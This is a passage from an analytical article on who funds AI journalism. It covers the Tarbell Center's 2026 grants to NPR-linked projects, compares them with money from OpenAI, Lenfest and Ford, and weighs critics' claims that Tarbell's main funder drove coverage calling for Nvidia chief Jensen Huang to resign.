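Defenders of Tarbell can fairly reply that much of the money now supporting journalism comes from donors with opinions about AI, including OpenAI. In October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft gave $10 million to a program at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Each company contributed $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software and credits, according to ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom that joined the program. OpenAI has since become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism, and Tofel puts its cash gifts to newsrooms at $25 million over the past few years. Tofel's total leaves out some large one-off gifts, but is still close to the $26 million that Manifund's database records for Tarbell from all donors since 2022.

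Tofel, who used to run ProPublica's business side and has consulted for Lenfest, thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards the money as marketing that might also soften demands for regulation. Tofel still thinks newsrooms should take it, provided they disclose it and invest just as seriously in holding AI companies to account. Tofel trusts editors to stay independent but warns that larger gifts make it more tempting "not to bite the hand offering it."

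The Lenfest money helps newsrooms use AI, whereas a Tarbell fellowship pays the salaries of reporters who write about it. A newsroom could build a transcription tool with OpenAI's credits and still investigate OpenAI. The risk is that the newsroom comes to depend on the company and covers it less critically, which is the same reluctance to offend a funder that critics suspect at Tarbell. OpenAI also has a direct commercial interest in that coverage.

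The Ford Foundation's support for the Pulitzer Center is a closer parallel. Ford's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* describes $525,000 in grants, approved in 2024 and increased in 2025, to train 1,000 journalists to cover AI. The stated aim was "refocusing policymaking discourse on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios." Ford hoped that training reporters would move the policy debate, probably in the opposite direction from Open Philanthropy, since loss of control and human extinction are the best-known hypothetical scenarios in AI policy. If anything, Ford was more open about wanting to change the debate in its grant text than Open Philanthropy was in its 2023 text.

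Ford's money, however, comes to $525 per journalist for a short course, which may change how a reporter thinks about AI but doesn't add anyone to the newsroom. A fellow in Tarbell's 2025 class could receive a stipend of up to $50,000 and spend nine months on a single beat.

Tarbell's firewall is not unusual either. Report for America's *Fundraising Guidelines* set out similar terms for a program that places reporters in local newsrooms.

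These comparisons make it hard to argue that Tarbell is uniquely compromised, or that a newsroom should refuse money from anyone with a view about AI, since it would then have to turn down Ford and OpenAI too. OpenAI also can't easily object in principle to interested parties funding the press, because it funds the press itself, but it was right about NBC's missing disclosure.

They do much less to answer the worry about selection, since Ford's preference for a different emphasis doesn't weaken a preference for applicants who fear AI. Opposing funders might balance each other across the press as a whole, but only if their money reaches reporters in similar amounts and by similar means. A salary is worth far more to a newsroom than a training course. Tofel is less worried about coming gifts from individuals who grew rich from AI than about corporate money, partly because he expects many donors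 with varied motives. Tarbell's money comes from individual fortunes, but nearly all of it comes through one funder.

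## The 2026 grants to NPR and the dispute over Nvidia coverage

Until 2026, Tarbell's outside funding went mostly to individual reporters and single stories. In October 2026 it began offering money to news organizations, and its first two institutional grants involved NPR, the American public radio network. The next month, critics cited one of those grants as evidence that Tarbell's main funder was behind hostile coverage of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

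### From paying reporters to funding newsrooms

The larger grant, $480,000, went to Machine Gods, a video podcast about AI. Its hosts are Kevin Roose, formerly of The New York Times, and Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer. They previously hosted Hard Fork, a Times podcast. Tani reported that the other grant gave NPR's Power and Influence desk $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power. The two grants account for about 7% of the $10 million that Tarbell has pledged to give out by the end of 2027.

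These grants are much bigger than Tarbell's earlier ones. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the new fund will normally give $50,000 to $500,000, with multimillion-dollar grants possible for selected projects. The same article puts the center's total commitments over the previous four years at about $400,000. That figure can't include fellows' pay, since stipends for the 2025 class alone could have reached $800,000. If it covers only grants for individual stories, Machine Gods received more in one award than all the reporters who got those grants combined.

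Existing outlets can apply for money to set up reporting teams, investigative units or sections devoted to AI, as can people starting new outlets or series. The priorities listed in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) largely match the subjects of the summer round of reporting grants, but add investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, reporting on AI incidents, and stories about AI's potential to transform society. Applications close on December 11, 2026, but Tarbell had already chosen the two NPR projects when it announced the fund.

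An institutional grant gives the funder a different kind of leverage over a newsroom than a fellowship does. Semafor lost one reporter when it ended a fellow's placement, but an editor whose whole team depends on a grant could lose the team if Tarbell declined to renew it.

That risk is probably small for the Power and Influence desk, which belongs to a large network. At the salaries Tarbell advertises for its next class of fellows, $250,000 would pay two or three reporters for a year. Machine Gods is a new show, and $480,000 could be a large part of its budget.

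The larger grant, for Machine Gods, probably went to its hosts' own venture rather than to NPR. Tani called the show NPR's podcast, but Roush lists it separately from NPR's desk and describes it as launching in partnership with the network. NPR (2026) announced in September that Roose and Newton were bringing their newest venture to the network. If their venture received the grant, the people with the most direct duty to resist pressure from Tarbell also benefit most from its money, although NPR has its own reputation to protect.

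### The conditions on the money

Roush reports that the terms let recipients keep complete control of their journalism. Crosson again pointed to Tarbell's firewall, according to Abu-Fadel. The center also names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

The last of these safeguards is only a request, and NBC's late disclosure showed how that can go wrong.

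Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that the center had not interfered in editorial decisions. Roose has an interest in defending the grant, and he was describing Newton's experience with an earlier arrangement. Still, if Tarbell had interfered, Newton would have had a good reason not to work with it again.

Crosson also said the new fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. Two grants to projects at the same network are too few to show whether it will. The next round will provide better evidence, especially if outlets that doubt the risks of advanced AI apply.

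OpenAI's support for newsrooms is also growing. In late September, it added $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's program, half in cash and half in credits, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Microsoft did not contribute this time.

### Transformer's call for Huang to resign

On November 9, 2026, Tarbell's publication, Transformer, ran *Jensen Huang should resign*, an editorial by its editor, Shakeel Hashim. Huang had just admitted to an affair, which many people believed was with a former senior executive at Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. US officials reportedly suspected the former executive of spying for China. Hashim (2026) argued that Huang's position was untenable whether or not that suspicion was correct.

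Hashim's first argument was about conflicts of interest. Under Nvidia's code of conduct, employees must avoid them and withdraw from any related decisions. Hashim acknowledged that nobody outside the company yet knew whether Huang had told the board or stepped back from decisions about Megaspeed. If Huang had done neither, Hashim wrote, that alone would be reason for him to resign.

Hashim's second argument was that Huang had misled the public. On October 29 Huang told Bloomberg that his dealings with the executive had all related to Megaspeed and were completely normal. An Nvidia spokesman said much the same to The New York Times. Hashim argued that these statements were false, that Huang must have known it, and that they could lead to lawsuits because news of the affair had hurt Nvidia's share price.

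The third concerned national security. Nvidia has repeatedly opposed American limits on chip exports to China, and officials suspected the executive of encouraging that position on China's behalf. Investigators were also looking into whether Megaspeed had smuggled Nvidia's chips into China.

The argument about misleading statements is the best supported, because it is based on comparing Huang's own words with his later admission. The conflict-of-interest argument depends on facts that Hashim admitted were missing, and the security argument depends mostly on official suspicions. Hashim said the case for resignation would still hold even if the worst suspicions were wrong.

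Nvidia announced Huang's resignation three days later, according to Patience (2026) in the AI industry newsletter *No Leather Jacket Required*. The company has since reinstated him. On December 3, Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, as Bond and Javaid (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. His testimony confirms that the smuggling was a serious subject, though it doesn't prove every suspicion in the editorial.

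### The charge against the funder

Critics, including the commentator Kevin Bass, saw the coverage as a campaign. They argued that Transformer had called for Huang's removal while Machine Gods covered the affair heavily, and that both were funded with Coefficient Giving's money. They also pointed to Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The financial website ZeroHedge carried the accusation.

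Transformer and Machine Gods are both linked to Coefficient Giving through Tarbell, which publishes Transformer and gave Machine Gods its grant. Coefficient Giving has supplied nearly nine-tenths of Tarbell's recorded funding. According to Transformer's staff page, Hashim is on Tarbell's leadership team and was previously head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement.

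Transformer is less clearly independent of Tarbell than its ethics policy suggests, because Hashim is on Tarbell's leadership team. Hashim wrote the editorial, and Tarbell funded Machine Gods, although his role gives him no authority over what Roose and Newton say.

Tarbell generally answers this kind of charge by pointing to the firewall. That would rule out an order to attack Huang, but not a preference for funding his likely critics.

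The critics also combined the accusation that the funder stood to make money from Huang's downfall with a separate one, that it wanted to weaken an opponent in the argument over AI risk.

#### A financial interest

The accusation of a financial interest holds only if Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving still stands to gain from Anthropic's success. An early investment doesn't establish that, because the shares may have changed hands. If a charity now holds them, for instance, a rise in their value would pay for more grants without making Moskovitz richer, though the funder would still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

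Anthropic would also need to benefit from Huang's troubles, which seems unlikely in the short term. Anthropic develops AI models, and Hashim's editorial lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among Huang's customers. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. Patience reported that it would price them on November 18 and start trading the next day, during the upheaval at Nvidia. Some cloud companies that Nvidia had helped finance were already finding it harder to raise money. An investor hoping for a successful Anthropic share sale had good reason to want less turmoil that month.

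A long-term benefit to Anthropic is more plausible. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who need advanced chips. Four days after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, the US government restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies. If the scandal made it harder for Nvidia to resist such limits, Anthropic could gain from weaker competitors. But OpenAI, Google and any other American developer could gain too, so this motive gives little reason to suspect Moskovitz in particular.

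Transformer's staff should have had no direct financial stake, because its ethics policy bars them from owning AI-related funds or individual shares in companies they cover, and from betting on those companies' share prices. Another Nvidia critic, Culper Research, published a report on Megaspeed in May 2026. Culper is an activist short seller, a firm that publicizes a company's problems while betting that its share price will fall.

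#### An ideological interest

The ideological charge fits the facts better. Huang is one of the most powerful people to dismiss the catastrophic risks that concern Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 he called such worries "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*), while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for outside oversight. People who fear an AI catastrophe could reasonably want Huang to have less influence over policy.

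Yet the editorial doesn't mention Huang's views on AI risk. Its arguments about conflicts of interest and misleading statements would apply to the head of any large public company. The argument about export controls is closer to Transformer's usual concerns, and an editor who opposed those controls might have been more sympathetic to Nvidia's lobbying. Hashim's outlook may well have affected what he emphasized and how quickly he called for a resignation, but his earlier job suggests he didn't get that outlook from Transformer's funder.

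Newton, too, was urging readers to take warnings about existential risk seriously before Tarbell announced its grant. In his September column *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) also called AI companies flawed messengers that people could reasonably suspect of marketing or seeking favorable regulation. Tarbell didn't need to persuade Newton to care about AI risk, but it may have preferred a host who already did. That would be a selection effect of the kind that critics found in the fellowship.

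### Who else covered the story

Transformer and Machine Gods pursued Huang after much larger news organizations had broken the story, which makes their common funder less suspicious. Bloomberg reported on the suspicions about Megaspeed in late 2025, many months before Tarbell announced its institutional fund. The New York Times published articles on October 29, November 6 and November 9, and CNBC covered the effect on Nvidia's share price. Hashim's editorial commented on this reporting and linked to it throughout.

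Some of that reporting required substantial work. According to *Nvidia*, a critical newsletter article (Dubitsky, 2026), Bloomberg used customs records to trace at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or roughly 136,000 chips, to a Megaspeed subsidiary. The Financial Times found that the Singapore arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had lent the subsidiary money.

Bloomberg has hosted Tarbell fellows, but a critic who attributes the coverage to one funder would also have to explain the coverage by the Times, the Financial Times and CNBC, and the decision by Nvidia's board to investigate. A much simpler explanation is that editors recognized a major story about one of the world's most important companies.

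Like Hashim, other writers wanted Huang to leave. Dubitsky called for him to go two days after the editorial, and Patience argued a week later that Nvidia might be better off without him. Neither was among the first recipients of Tarbell's institutional grants.

Heavy coverage on Machine Gods would also be easy to explain. The show is a twice-weekly podcast about AI, and within weeks of its launch the head of the leading AI chipmaker lost his job in a scandal involving China. Most technology podcasts would have covered that more than once. The hosts also had a reason to stay on good terms with executives such as Huang, since NPR had promised audiences "access to the leaders actively shaping the future of technology."

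The grant could still have increased the amount of coverage by paying for more reporting or production time, without determining what the hosts said. A shared funder is a reason to look for coordination, but to show it, critics would need more specific evidence, such as messages between the two outlets or an unpublished detail that both used at the same time.

### What readers and listeners needed to know

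Hashim's editorial carried no note about Coefficient Giving. Transformer's policy did not require one, because Nvidia is not a known funder and the editorial did not discuss Coefficient Giving. In that respect it differs from the NBC story. Moskovitz's link to Anthropic might deserve a mention in an article comparing Anthropic with a rival, but the editorial mentioned Anthropic only in a passing reference to its chief executive.

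Transformer's policy includes a right of reply. The publication says it will always contact the people and companies it criticizes before publication, put the claims to them and reflect any relevant response. Hashim quoted the board's statement and the earlier denials, but did not say whether he had asked Huang or Nvidia about the call to resign. He may have asked and received no useful answer, but saying so would have helped readers judge whether Transformer had followed its own rule.

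For Machine Gods, the most important disclosure concerns Newton's fiancé, not Tarbell. He has worked at Anthropic as a software engineer since January 2025, according to Platformer's *Ethics policy*. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate, and Newton owns no individual shares. Newton promises to link to these facts at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry as a whole, even if the column doesn't mention Anthropic. The September column on AI safety included the link.

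By that standard, Machine Gods should disclose the relationship whenever it discusses Nvidia at length. It should also tell listeners about Tarbell's grant, which is large enough to matter to a new show. The Power and Influence desk has a similar obligation if it uses Tarbell's money to cover Huang, since Nvidia's lobbying and its sales to China are clearly within the subject of its grant.
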